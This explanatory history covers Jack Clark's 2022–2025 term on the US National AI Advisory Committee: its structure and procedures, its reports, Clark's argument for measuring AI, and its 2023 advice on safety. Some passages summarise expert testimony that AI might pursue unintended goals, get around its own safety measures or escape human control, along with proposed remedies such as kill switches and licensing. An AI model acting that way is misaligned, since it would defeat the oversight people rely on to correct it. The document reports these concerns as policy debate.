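# Jack Clark on the US National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 to 2025

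## What the committee was and how Clark came to sit on it

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the President of the United States on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress provided for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the Department of Commerce named its first 27 members in April 2022. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was one of them. He served one three-year term, from April 2022 to April 2025, according to the committee's web page, *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025).

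Members received no salary and had no power to give orders. They could only write advice, vote on it and submit it. Almost all of it went out in the name of the whole membership, so how much of a text anyone can credit to Clark depends on how the committee turned drafts into finished texts.

### The founding law

The Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence authorisation bill. It created a National AI Initiative, meant to keep the country ahead in AI research, make it the world leader in trustworthy AI, prepare workers for the technology, and coordinate the AI work of civilian agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence services. A new White House office, the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), was to carry out much of the work. The committee advises the President and the NAIIO, which also gives the committee technical and administrative support under the U.S. Code.

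Section 5104 of the Act covers the committee. Its current version in the U.S. Code, under the heading *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, lists 13 subjects for advice. Several concern how the Initiative is run, such as whether it needs updating or distributes its money sensibly. Others are broader policy questions, including American competitiveness, workers displaced by AI, cooperation with allies, and who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law. Another is whether the Initiative deals adequately with ethical, legal, safety and security issues.

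The third subject is the state of the science, including "progress toward artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means an AI that can match humans across most intellectual tasks, though Congress did not define the term in the section. This duty was probably the closest to the work of Clark's company, which was building large general-purpose models.

Congress also required a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, to study issues such as bias in facial recognition. Clark did not sit on it, but its advice had to go through the full committee, which included him.

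The law required the committee to produce its first report by 1 January 2022 and further reports at least every three years. The first deadline passed before the committee had any members.

### From 487 nominations to 27 members

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the committee in September 2021, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Establishes National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. On 8 September, the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, published the formal notice, *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. The notice gave people until 25 October to nominate themselves or someone else. Nominees had to be eminent in a relevant field, and registered federal lobbyists could not serve in an individual capacity.

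In its Year 1 report, NAIAC (2023) counted 487 separate nominations that arrived on time. The call for nominations covered both the committee's 27 seats and its law enforcement subcommittee. Commerce also sought recommendations from Congress, industry, nonprofits, scientific bodies and the defence and law enforcement communities. Officials then ran security and conflict of interest reviews on the people they had selected. Each candidate submitted a financial disclosure statement and certified that they were neither a registered lobbyist nor a foreign agent. Members also had to be US citizens.

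The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that administers the committee, announced the members on 14 April 2022 in *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. The announcement gives only each member's name and employer, in Clark's case "Jack Clark, Anthropic", and no reasons for choosing them.

The committee later gave April 2022 as the date of its establishment, although it was announced in September 2021. It legally existed for the seven months in between but had no members.

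The committee first met on 4 May 2022 for two hours, with a public webcast, and members could attend at the Commerce Department in Washington, according to the Federal Register notice (2022). MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, reported that Raimondo told the new members that turning up to meetings would not be enough and that Commerce needed their time and effort.

Members were paid only travel expenses. They served three-year terms, and the Secretary could allow a second. In the original charter, signed on 13 September 2021 and published as *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, NIST estimated running costs at about $300,000 a year, plus one and a half staff positions. In the renewed charter, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), the estimate rose to $750,000 and two positions.

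### Clark and the people beside him

Clark began his career as a technology journalist. He then became policy director of OpenAI, the AI company that later released ChatGPT, and went on to co-found Anthropic. He also writes Import AI, a newsletter on AI and AI policy. *Jack Clark*, a profile by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, says the newsletter had more than 25,000 readers at the time. It also lists him as a non-resident fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

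Two of his other posts involved measuring AI. He co-chaired the steering committee of the AI Index, a Stanford initiative that collects data on the field for policymakers, researchers, journalists and the public. In Stanford HAI's *Presenting the 2022 AI Index Report*, he explains the findings of that year's edition, which came out on 16 March 2022, four weeks before his appointment. He also co-chaired a working group on AI and compute at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. "Compute" is the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. So Commerce had picked an executive with a commercial stake in AI policy who also helped assemble public data about AI. The announcement doesn't indicate which of these, if either, led to his appointment.

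One of the 27, Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation, resigned in October 2022 to take a job at Commerce. That left 26, Clark included, and the Year 1 report has a biography of each. Sorted by main employer, they look like this:

| Employer | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, NVIDIA, Anthropic |
| Universities | 7 | Stanford, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon |
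| Nonprofits | 5 | EqualAI, Data & Society |
| Trade unions | 1 | AFL-CIO Technology Institute |
| Trade associations | 1 | BSA, which represents software companies |

Thirteen of the 26 members came from companies or the trade association. The chair, Miriam Vogel, came from the nonprofit EqualAI, and the vice chair, James Manyika, from Google. Neither OpenAI nor Meta had an employee on the committee. Congress had named federal laboratories and disability rights organisations among the places to look for expertise, but no member's listed employer was either of those.

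Like Clark, Keith Strier of NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, had a background in measuring compute. He had been founding co-chair of an OECD task force on the subject. A member's employer is not a reliable guide to their opinions. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran a company, joined three other members from a union, a nonprofit and a law school in urging the US to put civil and human rights ahead of corporate concerns.

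### How a draft became advice

At its first meeting, the committee divided itself into five working groups, with each member on two of them. Clark served on those for research and competitiveness. The working groups gathered facts, heard from experts and drafted material, but they could not send it to the President, the NAIIO, the Secretary of Commerce or NIST. Under NIST's charter, the full committee had to debate and adopt any recommendation before sending it.

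Who wrote the committee's reports is less clear than this suggests. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, followed the committee closely and often critically. Its page *National AI Advisory Committee (US)* reproduces the terms of a contract that NIST announced in July 2022 with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research contractor. The contractor's tasks included drafting the committee's reports from its own research and members' input. In a letter to the committee, CAIDP asked it either to justify hiring a contractor to do this or to have the members write their report themselves. In the Year 1 report, however, NAIAC credited the content to the five working groups and presented it as the consensus of the full committee. Both accounts can be true, and under either one, Clark's membership of a working group is not enough to attribute a paragraph on its subject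 to him.

The committee then held a meeting, generally open to the public. A NIST employee, the designated federal officer, called or approved every meeting, approved the agenda, attended, and could adjourn the session. The public could send written comments, and the organisers set aside about 15 minutes to address them at the first meeting. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs such panels, also gives the public a right to see minutes, drafts and working papers. In October 2022, CAIDP complained that the committee had not posted its meeting records or the comments it had received. The comments on the October meeting were posted after CAIDP sent a letter.

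Then the members voted. The committee could act only with a quorum, which was a simple majority of the members without a conflict of interest in the matter, or half of them if the membership was an even number. With 26 members and no conflicts, 13 were enough. According to the minutes of a February 2024 meeting (NAIAC, 2024), the chair called for a vote, each member present gave a position by name, and the majority decided. Members could also answer "approve with edits". A roll call like this is much better evidence of Clark's position than his name on a membership list.

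The committee's adopted reports went through the Secretary of Commerce to the President and to ten committees of Congress, five in each chamber. In its second year the committee also began to issue shorter texts, because a yearly report was too slow to keep up with events. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) sorts most of these into recommendations, which ask the government to act; findings, which set out conclusions about the facts; and statements, which declare a position. NAIAC's web page listed the findings and statements under "non-decisional documents", which suggests that neither should be read as a request to the President.

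The committee's advice is not binding, since under its charter it functions "solely as an advisory body". The President and federal agencies can adopt, change or ignore its recommendations. The closest thing to an obligation is a duty to reply under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which CAIDP quotes. Within a year of a public report from a presidential advisory committee, the President or a delegate must tell Congress what action they propose, or why they propose none.

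### Conflicts of interest and speaking for oneself

The charter allowed outside members to serve either as representatives of a particular interest or as special government employees, whom the government appoints for their own expertise and who are subject to federal ethics law. The first members, including Clark, served as special government employees, so formally he voted as an individual and not as Anthropic's delegate.

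The ethics rules nevertheless treated the company's financial interests as his own. As NAIAC summarised them, a member may not take part in a federal matter in which they have a financial interest. The same applies if the interest belongs to a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, a prospective employer, or an organisation that the member serves as an officer, director or employee. The prohibition covers matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract with a named company, and matters of general applicability, such as a rule for a whole class of companies. A member with such an interest must withdraw from the discussion and the vote, unless an exception applies or officials grant a waiver.

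Another rule, for looser ties, applies to matters in which a party is an organisation that the member worked for within the past year or actively participates in.

As an Anthropic executive, Clark would have had to leave any committee discussion of a government contract with the company. He could have discussed a campaign to teach the public about AI, which would hardly have affected Anthropic's finances. Advice on how the government should test advanced models, or on what their developers should have to report, was a harder case. Only a few companies build such models, so a rule covering all of them would still affect Anthropic. How far Clark could take part in those discussions depended on the exceptions and waivers.

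Members from Google, Microsoft and Amazon were in the same position. A strict reading would have excluded many of the people Commerce had recruited for their knowledge of the industry. The committee could still have worked, because only members without a conflict count toward the quorum. If all 12 company employees had withdrawn from a matter, 14 members would have remained, and seven of them would have been a quorum.

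NIST wrote in the 2024 charter that special government employees must complete ethics training and file a financial disclosure form every year. The form is confidential, so outsiders reading the minutes cannot compare Clark's holdings with the agenda.

Under the last rule, a member who mentioned the committee in a personal public statement had to add that the views were their own and did not represent those of the committee, NIST, the Commerce Department, the President or other listed offices. Because Clark wrote a newsletter, he was more likely than most members to need this disclaimer. He could write about AI policy without it as long as he didn't mention his membership.

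The Year 1 report carries a disclaimer that it is collective work and does not necessarily give the complete opinion of any member or any member's organisation. Clark gives his own view, under his name, in a short note among the member perspectives at the back.

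## The first year and the case for measuring AI, May 2022 to May 2023

Clark served on two of the committee's five working groups in its first year. Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, and Ashley Llorens of Microsoft co-chaired one of them, the nine-member group on Leadership in Research and Development. Its job was to work out how the US could stay ahead in AI research and what the government should fund in the long run. It also handled the committee's legal duty to look at progress toward artificial general intelligence. The committee's Year 1 report mentions artificial general intelligence only where it reproduces that duty.

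Clark's other group, U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness, also had nine members. Yll Bajraktari, who had earlier run the National Security Commission on AI, chaired it. Despite its name, much of the group's work was on government administration: how the NAIIO operated, how agencies coordinated their AI projects, and which existing laws were obstacles.

### Four meetings

The full committee met four times before it finished the report. In May 2022 it heard mostly from senior officials. On 12 October, at Stanford University, it held five panels with outside experts, one on each working group's subject. The chair, Miriam Vogel, later said in a public discussion that the working groups had invited the experts themselves (Brookings Institution, *The Future of AI*, transcript, 2023). In February 2023 the committee met at the software company SAS in North Carolina and began to discuss proposals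 for the report. On 25 April it discussed a draft in public at the Commerce Department.

It is unclear what Clark said at these meetings. In the Year 1 report, NAIAC (2023) directed readers to its website for agendas, recordings and minutes, but a January 2025 copy of the site lists only dates and times for the first four meetings. In a document list from the same month, NAIAC (2025) asked anyone who wanted minutes to contact its staff.

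There is also no roll call to show how Clark voted on the report, or whether he was in the room. The committee presented the text as its consensus, and he probably supported it, since he wrote a warm note for the back of it.

### Clark's note on measurement

Ten of the 26 members contributed personal perspectives to the report, in seven signed notes. Clark's note, about 200 words long, is the best evidence of his own views that year. He opens with a lesson from his time in the industry: "You can't manage what you can't measure."

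He then describes how AI developers improve a model or reduce its harmful traits. They start with a qualitative observation that the model has some strange attribute "X" they would like to understand. Next they look for a way to turn the observation into a number. Once they have a metric, they can keep measuring their systems against it and add it to their evaluation suites, the sets of tests they run on their models.

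Clark gives no example, but flattery would be one. If testers noticed that a model tends to agree with people who are plainly wrong, they could write several hundred questions that each contain a false claim and count how often the model goes along with it. They could then run the same questions on the next version to see whether the problem has got better or worse.

In the second half of the note, Clark applies this to government. He writes that much of the committee's advice has the same goal, and that making the whole AI ecosystem "more legible and quantifiable" would help AI policy. He argues that the easier the ecosystem is to measure, the easier it will be to design policies that increase AI's benefits and reduce or remove its harmful features. He ends by acknowledging that much work remains, but is confident that the committee and the growing AI policy community can make a difference.

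The comparison between a company and a government is imperfect, because a developer owns its model and can test it at any time, while a government mostly depends on others for information about AI in the wider economy. A government may also have to pass a law before it can fix a problem it finds, whereas a company can usually make the fix itself.

Clark's description of the report is also a little generous. At most seven of its 24 recommended actions are substantially about measuring, testing or disclosing something. The rest are largely about jobs, money, training and diplomacy.

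### What the committee proposed

The report is dated May 2023, and the committee announced it on 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023). It has four themes, 14 objectives and 24 actions:

| Theme | Objectives | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 | Adopt NIST's risk framework; create new AI posts in government |
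| Research and development | 3 | 3 | Set up an observatory; build a national research resource |
| Workforce and opportunity | 2 | 6 | Improve labour market data; train civil servants |
| International cooperation | 4 | 5 | Found a research institute with allies; fund AI diplomacy |

The longest theme starts with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from January 2023 on how organisations can identify, measure and manage AI risks. The committee wanted the President to order at least three agencies to try the framework and report back within a year. It also suggested that the government use its purchasing rules to push contractors toward the framework.

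Other proposals under this theme covered the subjects of Clark's competitiveness group, which had no theme of its own. The NAIIO had been without a director since August 2022 and had mostly run on three full-time staff on loan from elsewhere. The committee asked for a new director and at least six permanent employees. It also proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer for the whole government, a senior official in charge of AI at each agency, and an Emerging Technology Council that the Vice President might lead.

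The committee backed a Justice Department request for at least $4.45 million for civil rights enforcement. At the time, the department listed one attorney in its civil rights programme on AI and wanted 24 full-time employees.

The committee's workforce proposals included a Digital Service Academy to train technologists. Its first class would have 500 students, who would repay their education with five years of government work. The committee also wanted lower immigration barriers for technical talent. It proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute with allies such as Japan, France and the United Kingdom, at a cost of at least $60 million over five years.

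The research theme covered the subjects of Clark's other group. One action was to build the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of data and computing power for researchers who can't afford their own. Here the committee warned against giving industry still more power, which is notable because so many of its members worked for companies. The second action was to fund sociotechnical research, which studies AI together with the people and institutions that use it, and the third was the observatory.

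### The AI Research and Innovation Observatory

The proposal closest to Clark's note was the AI Research and Innovation Observatory, a federal body that would have tracked progress in AI and kept the rest of the government informed. The committee argued that officials were making spending and policy decisions about a fast-moving technology without up-to-date knowledge of what it could do, and that no existing centre was responsible for supplying that knowledge.

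The committee divided the work into three functions: measure, analyse and inform. Under the first, it listed areas where data was especially scarce:

- federal funding for AI research
- the government's own use of AI
- the size and maturity of the research ecosystem that federal money supports
- the AI priorities of individual agencies, and of agencies taken together
- the environmental cost of AI

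Part of the problem was that agencies had no standard way to record which projects involved AI. Much AI work takes place within projects on other subjects. A grant for research on crop disease that also pays for an image classifier, for example, may never show up in a count of AI spending. The observatory would therefore recommend common labels and help agencies apply them to their programmes, projects and budgets.

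It would also have looked beyond the government. The committee wanted it to monitor frontier research in companies and universities, in the US and abroad, and to identify both dramatic progress and gaps in what AI systems could do.

The analysis would have combined federal data with work already under way at universities and think tanks to give a single picture of AI research around the world and the American place in it. The observatory would have used this picture to identify neglected fields where AI might do a lot of good, and to work out what kinds of support had helped such fields in the past. It would have needed sandboxes to try out ideas, which are controlled environments where people can test AI on real or simulated data under different regulatory requirements.

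Finally, the observatory would brief agencies and publish its findings for officials and the public at least once every three years, and ideally more often. AI was changing much faster than that. Reggie Townsend, a committee member from SAS, pointed out in the Brookings Institution discussion that a far better version of ChatGPT had arrived about four months after the first. The AI Index, whose steering committee Clark co-chaired, already did a similar job every year. The committee acknowledged this in a footnote but said it wanted a compilation with the government's authority and broader perspective.

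The committee suggested housing the observatory at the National Science Foundation, in the proposed National AI Research Resource, or wherever else seemed appropriate. It did not propose a budget, a staff, or any legal power to demand information from companies or agencies.

### The missing AI plans

The best illustration of the data problem is in the report's appendix. A 2019 executive order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for following White House guidance on AI regulation. Of 40 cabinet-level and independent regulatory agencies, 36 had published no plan. The four that had were the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, and the Environmental Protection Agency. (The foreign aid agency USAID, which was not among the 40, had also published one.)

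Another order required agencies to publish inventories of how they used AI. Of 23 large agencies known to have a significant use for AI, 13 had published nothing. Of all 220 agencies that the order might cover, about 80% had published nothing, but this figure is less certain because the order did not make clear whether an agency with nothing to list had to publish a notice saying so.

The committee took these numbers from a study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho at Stanford. Ho was also on the committee, in the competitiveness group with Clark. The committee used the figures to argue for stronger AI leadership inside agencies, but did not connect them to the observatory.

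The figures still fit Clark's argument well. People might have suspected that agencies were ignoring the orders, but counting showed how widespread the problem was, and anyone could repeat the count a year later. The figures also give reason for caution about the observatory. Most of these agencies had not published what presidential orders already required, so a new office that could only offer to help them label their data might not have done much better.

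### Where the idea may have come from

Clark had made a similar proposal before he joined the committee. In 2021 he and Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that traditional governance struggles to keep pace with AI, and that governments should invest in their own capacity to measure and monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. With better information, governments could steer the technology in useful directions and notice threats sooner.

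The observatory was based on the same idea, a permanent public capacity to monitor AI. But Whittlestone and Clark wanted early warning of harmful systems and of capabilities that could transform the strategic situation, while the committee was more interested in research policy, such as where federal money went and which fields deserved more of it. An observatory that monitored the frontier could also have provided some early warning, but the committee did not make this the main reason to build one.

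Another likely influence was Catherine Aiken, director of data science at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who testified on the research and development panel at the October 2022 meeting. She told the committee that US agencies, research teams and companies shared no standard definition of AI, so even counting federal AI grants required custom methods. She also said there was no central collection of data on AI research, and recommended a public dashboard of government grants.

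On these practical points, the observatory looks more like Aiken's testimony than the 2021 paper. Aiken wanted to go further than the committee did. She argued that publications, patents and investment had come to define progress in AI when they were only steps toward it. She suggested measuring AI incident reports, how many organisations use AI, how many audits they carry out, and how the public is responding. She warned that relying on accepted measures can distort people's understanding of what they are trying to measure. That is a useful caution about Clark's slogan, because people can manage a metric well even if it is a bad one.

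These events may be connected, but the evidence is circumstantial. Clark's working group covered research and development, and the working groups chose their own experts. Clark was a non-resident fellow at Aiken's centre, which had worked on the 2022 AI Index. NIST listed Clark as a panellist on how to measure AI risk in its materials for a discussion of the risk framework, while Aiken moderated a different panel.

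The safest conclusion from this evidence is that the committee adopted an observatory proposal that Clark had good reason to like. The evidence does not prove that he wrote it or that he invited Aiken. People who work on the same subject and know each other's work can have similar ideas, and two other committee members took part in the same NIST panel as Clark, David Danks as a panelist and Navrina Singh as moderator. The proposal's footnotes cite the AI Index and an OECD report on the environmental cost of AI, but not the 2021 paper. Any of the eight other people in the working group could have drafted the proposal.

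### The case for starting with rights

Four members criticised the committee's approach in their joint note. They were Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, Liz O'Sullivan of the AI company Vera, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, and the law professor Frank Pasquale. Haven and O'Sullivan were in the research and development group with Clark.

The four welcomed many of the recommendations as useful for immediate needs but objected that the committee had no foundation for them. They had wanted it to base its work on a framework of rights such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. The Blueprint has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The report refers to the Blueprint, but the four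 called this "insufficient".

They asked for legislation, beginning with basic data privacy protections, and for audits and impact assessments that give people a remedy when AI harms them. They also wanted the committee to look at workers hired, monitored and fired by algorithms, and at AI in the criminal justice system. Data & Society's *Member Perspective* is an earlier version of the note, from the public draft of the report. It refers to overwhelming evidence of AI's "societal impact", where the final text has "societal impacts and harms".

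The four disagreed with the committee about what should come first, not about whether to measure, since an audit is a kind of measurement. If a test showed that a hiring system rejected disabled applicants twice as often as others, the result alone wouldn't determine whether the employer should fix the system, stop using it or compensate the applicants. Someone has to decide what the applicants are owed, and the four wanted the committee to settle that at the start. Clark's reasoning works best where people already agree that attribute "X" is bad.

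The committee did not answer the note directly, but the report contains a partial response. Its introduction lists core beliefs that closely follow the Blueprint's five principles. The committee also wanted the new Chief Responsible AI Officer to draw on the Blueprint. So the committee accepted much of the Blueprint's content, but did not make it the basis for everything else or call on Congress to turn it into law.

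### The complaint about secrecy

CAIDP objected to how the committee was preparing the report as well as to missing records. In its letter of 28 October 2022, CAIDP challenged the hiring of a report-writer and asked the committee to publish all documents prepared for members, give the public a meaningful part in the work and set up the law enforcement subcommittee. It requested a formal response by 11 November.

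CAIDP's page on the committee includes no such response. After the February 2023 meeting, CAIDP alleged that the committee had violated federal law by making only the agenda public. In a 3 March statement, CAIDP (2023) said its earlier concerns remained and asked the committee to let the public comment on the draft recommendations.

The task force that planned the National AI Research Resource was a good comparison. It had published an interim report in 2022, taken comments on it for five weeks and held a public listening session. It received only 24 responses, but people had at least been able to read the proposals before commenting.

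NAIAC counted 51 public comments by March 2023. Only nine of the entries it listed were letters or other submissions from named people, and the tenth was a batch of questions people sent when they registered for the first meeting. All of these arrived before the draft was public.

The committee met some of the demands. It put the draft online around the time of the April meeting, a few weeks before the final version, although this was a much looser arrangement than the task force's. The Secretary of Commerce also approved the members of the law enforcement subcommittee that April, almost a year after Vogel had authorised it. As for the hired report-writer, the report's acknowledgements list dozens of people by name, but the report does not mention the Institute for Defense Analyses.

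In its second year, the committee held public sessions nearly every month, according to NAIAC's *Year Two Insights Report* (2024). The four dissenting members and CAIDP had asked for more public deliberation, but the committee did not present the new schedule as a response to either.

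## Generative AI, existential risk and the AI Safety Institute, June to December 2023

The committee reorganised itself around the time it delivered its first report. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*, a press release of 22 June 2023, lists nine focus areas that replaced the five working groups. Some continued earlier work, such as those on the workforce and international cooperation. Others were new, including those on procurement, regulation and the safety of generative AI. ChatGPT had come out almost seven months earlier, and the committee planned to look for ways to work to shorter deadlines.

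From June to December 2023 the committee held eight numbered meetings, compared with four in its first year. The June meeting had four sessions and 27 outside speakers, most of them from civil rights groups, unions and groups for people underrepresented in AI. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists 17 texts from July to December, ten of them recommendations.

The committee's published documents do not show which groups Clark joined in 2023. NAIAC's Year Two report lists the groups' members as of April 2024, when there were only five groups. Clark was then in the AI Futures group, chaired by Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University and Haniyeh Mahmoudian of the AI company DataRobot, with three other members. An AI Futures group already existed in June 2023, so he may have been in it from the start, but he could also have joined when the groups merged.

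Clark was not in the group on Rights-Respecting AI. *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan et al., 2023) lists the group's four members, the same four who had criticised the first report for lacking a foundation in rights.

### Future risks and the August hearing

In July, the working group on regulation published a short guide, NAIAC's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* (2023), with a disclaimer that the opinions are not those of the full committee. The group listed nine kinds of harm that people want regulation to prevent, from ordinary errors and bias to existential risk, which usually means human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It linked existential risk to systems that approach artificial general intelligence but do not share human values. It declined to judge whether any of the nine concerns was valid,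 urgent or more important than the others.

The group's main argument was that people who call for regulation often don't make clear which harm they want to prevent, and that remedies for different harms can conflict. It used computing power as an example. A government worried about pollution might tax energy-hungry computing, but the tax would hinder researchers if the government also wanted them to have more computing power to test AI for inaccuracy. A government might also restrict access to computing power to reduce existential risk, or expand domestic access to make the country more competitive.

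On 3 August, at a hearing organised by the AI Futures group, the committee heard from Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Bengio and Rossi also sent written comments, which appear in NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments*. In October the committee published the results of the hearing as *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023).

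The first of its four findings covered misuse, unintended effects and failures of safety measures. A system designed to increase clicks, for example, might also make society more polarised. The second covered jobs, inequality, privacy and misinformation. The third covered catastrophic risks, including bioweapons, cyberattacks, election interference and AI that acts in ways its developers don't fully understand.

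The committee described many of the catastrophic risks as the earlier ones "taken to their extreme". It noted, but did not try to settle, experts' disagreements about whether AI could become superhuman, whether any of the risks were existential, and how likely they were.

The committee's evidence for the more speculative claims was thin. It cited a Forbes Advisor list of AI statistics for the concern that AI might act unpredictably. To support the possibility that AI systems will find ways around their own safety measures, it cited a New York Times article about researchers who had got around chatbots' safety controls, which is a real but different problem.

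The fourth finding listed remedies that experts had suggested. One was to divide safety research into two parts. Academics would openly publish work on making AI safe, while researchers doing classified work would look for defences against malicious users and against accidental loss of control over AI. For this proposal, the committee cited Bengio's late-July testimony to the US Senate. Other suggestions were to license some AI systems, make companies' voluntary safety commitments compulsory, and require "kill switches" for rogue AI. These went well beyond anything the full committee recommended that autumn.

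### The statement on existential risk

NAIAC published its shortest text of the year, the two-sentence *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), in October. The committee wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or "crowd out the consideration of opportunities that benefit society".

The statement says that existing risks need attention and that AI's benefits deserve consideration. It leaves open whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how likely that is, and whether the government should do anything about it.

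Still, the statement's warning is one-sided. The committee warned that talk of existential risk might distract people from present harms, but did not warn of the reverse. It gave no example of either kind of distraction. In a later summary of its work, NAIAC (2024) referred to a "focus on existential risks", whereas the original mentioned only "arguments" about them. The later warning is slightly broader, since a focus could include research and regulation as well as debate.

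The statement includes no names or vote count. The members probably adopted it on 19 October, at the committee's only public meeting that month, but NAIAC's archived website gives only the date and time of that meeting. Clark might have voted for the statement, voted against it or been absent.

NIST lists one written comment for the October meeting, *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group unconnected to the similarly named CAIDP. The group argues for much more attention to catastrophic risk and points to the committee's legal duty to advise on progress toward artificial general intelligence.

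In the comment, the group's director, Thomas Larsen, argued that AI had a significant chance of posing serious threats to national security within three to ten years. Larsen (2023) was concerned that AI might pursue goals its designers did not intend, and that people might use AI to build weapons. He said that the computing power used to train advanced systems was growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year, and that AI was beginning to automate parts of AI research, which could speed up progress further. He accepted that forecasts of AI had often been wrong in both directions, but thought it unwise to be confident that smarter-than-human AI was far away.

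Larsen wanted a government registry of advanced AI chips and a federal office that would license new frontier models (the most advanced ones) and could pause a dangerous project in an emergency. He criticised reliance on voluntary standards such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. He argued that some companies would not adopt such standards and that those that did would have a financial incentive to keep them weak.

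Larsen and Bengio both wanted the government to prepare for a loss of control over AI. This is compatible with the committee's statement, because a government can prepare for future dangers while dealing with present ones. The disagreement is over how to divide limited money and attention, and the committee offered no rule for that.

### Older models, open models and incidents

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, but some of these covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. NAIAC's *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (October 2023) pointed out that this left out many systems already in wide use. People might use them to learn how to make a chemical weapon, to obtain private information or to produce harmful content quickly. The committee called the size of these risks "largely unknown".

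It recommended that, where a company controls access to a system, the government encourage the company to extend its commitments to less advanced models, especially those on independent testing and sharing information about risks. For systems that anyone can download and change, it recommended that NIST work with universities, companies and civil society to develop test environments and methods.

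Open systems are harder to assess because there is no fixed version to test: someone can download a model, remove its safeguards and release the result. Companies had the most experience trying to break generative AI, but faced legal and technical obstacles to working on other people's open models. Universities and nonprofits could work on them more easily but often lacked the experience. The committee also valued open systems, which let small companies and individuals use AI they could not afford to build.

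In a parenthetical remark, the committee took no position on whether AI itself was likely to threaten humanity, as opposed to helping people threaten it. This remark is more explicit than the existential risk statement.

NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team. The team would keep a catalogue of incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, test models, warn people about new problems and coordinate the response. The committee's examples included deepfake videos, systems that leak users' information, and effects of AI on the stability of financial markets. Some of the work would be classified, because the team would also deal with chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

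The committee modelled its proposal on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA set up in the 1980s to deal with threats to computer networks. DARPA put the team inside an existing research centre, the Software Engineering Institute, and had a basic version running within several months. The committee wanted to take the same approach, with the Commerce Department leading and other agencies sharing the cost. It argued that incident databases, hacking events and voluntary commitments were useful but too piecemeal to replace a permanent institution.

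The Software Engineering Institute belongs to Carnegie Mellon, where Krishnan was a professor, so he is a more obvious source for this proposal than Clark, although the committee named no author.

In November the committee recommended a pilot system for reporting "adverse events", meaning harm from AI systems already in use. Developers, users and organisations that deploy AI would be able to file reports. Tests before release cannot catch everything, which is also why drug regulators collect reports of side effects. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that such systems can start small, without a new agency or a large budget.

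A pilot has a weakness if companies can choose not to report their own failures. Committee member Daniel Ho went further in his testimony to a House subcommittee on 6 December, recommending a mandatory system (Ho, 2023, *Daniel E. Ho's Testimony Before the House Oversight and Accountability*).

### Money for the AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute began at NIST in November 2023. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023), published that December, gave advice on how to make the institute work.

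Its main point was that the institute needed enough money to do its own research. The committee welcomed the consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits that NIST was assembling to help, but did not want volunteers alone to lead sensitive or essential work. The October executive order on AI had set tight deadlines, and much of the work depended on methods the institute had yet to produce. The committee wanted a neutral federal agency to set the research agenda and do key parts of the research itself.

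It did not name a sum, but for comparison it cited the UK's initial £100 million for its own safety institute and the roughly $100 million budget of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. It also said that the National Institutes of Health spent 83% of its money on outside grants and 11% on its own researchers. The institute would need full-time researchers, computing resources and support staff to do both kinds of work.

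The committee suggested nine areas of work for the institute, including authentication of AI-generated content, an auditing framework and a "safe harbor" where companies could share information about failures. Another was a version of the observatory from the first report, now with full-time staff, a rotating group of experts and a specific institutional home.

This is close to what Clark's company wanted. In April, Anthropic (2023) had called for NIST to get 22 more AI positions than it had that year, about half of which NIST had already requested. Anthropic argued that sensible AI policy depends on quantitative assessment and that NIST was uniquely suited to lead that work.

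But the committee had also asked in its first report for more money for NIST's AI work, and many of its members could have supported the idea for their own reasons. The December text does not name its drafters or record whether anyone withdrew because of a conflict of interest.

### The other papers

Much of the committee's work that autumn had little to do with advanced models. The committee proposed a programme to give adults a second chance to gain skills, a campaign to help older workers, veterans and caregivers find careers involving AI, and a national AI literacy campaign. It also asked agencies to make buying AI well a higher priority and to include the subject in their plans for a presidential transition.

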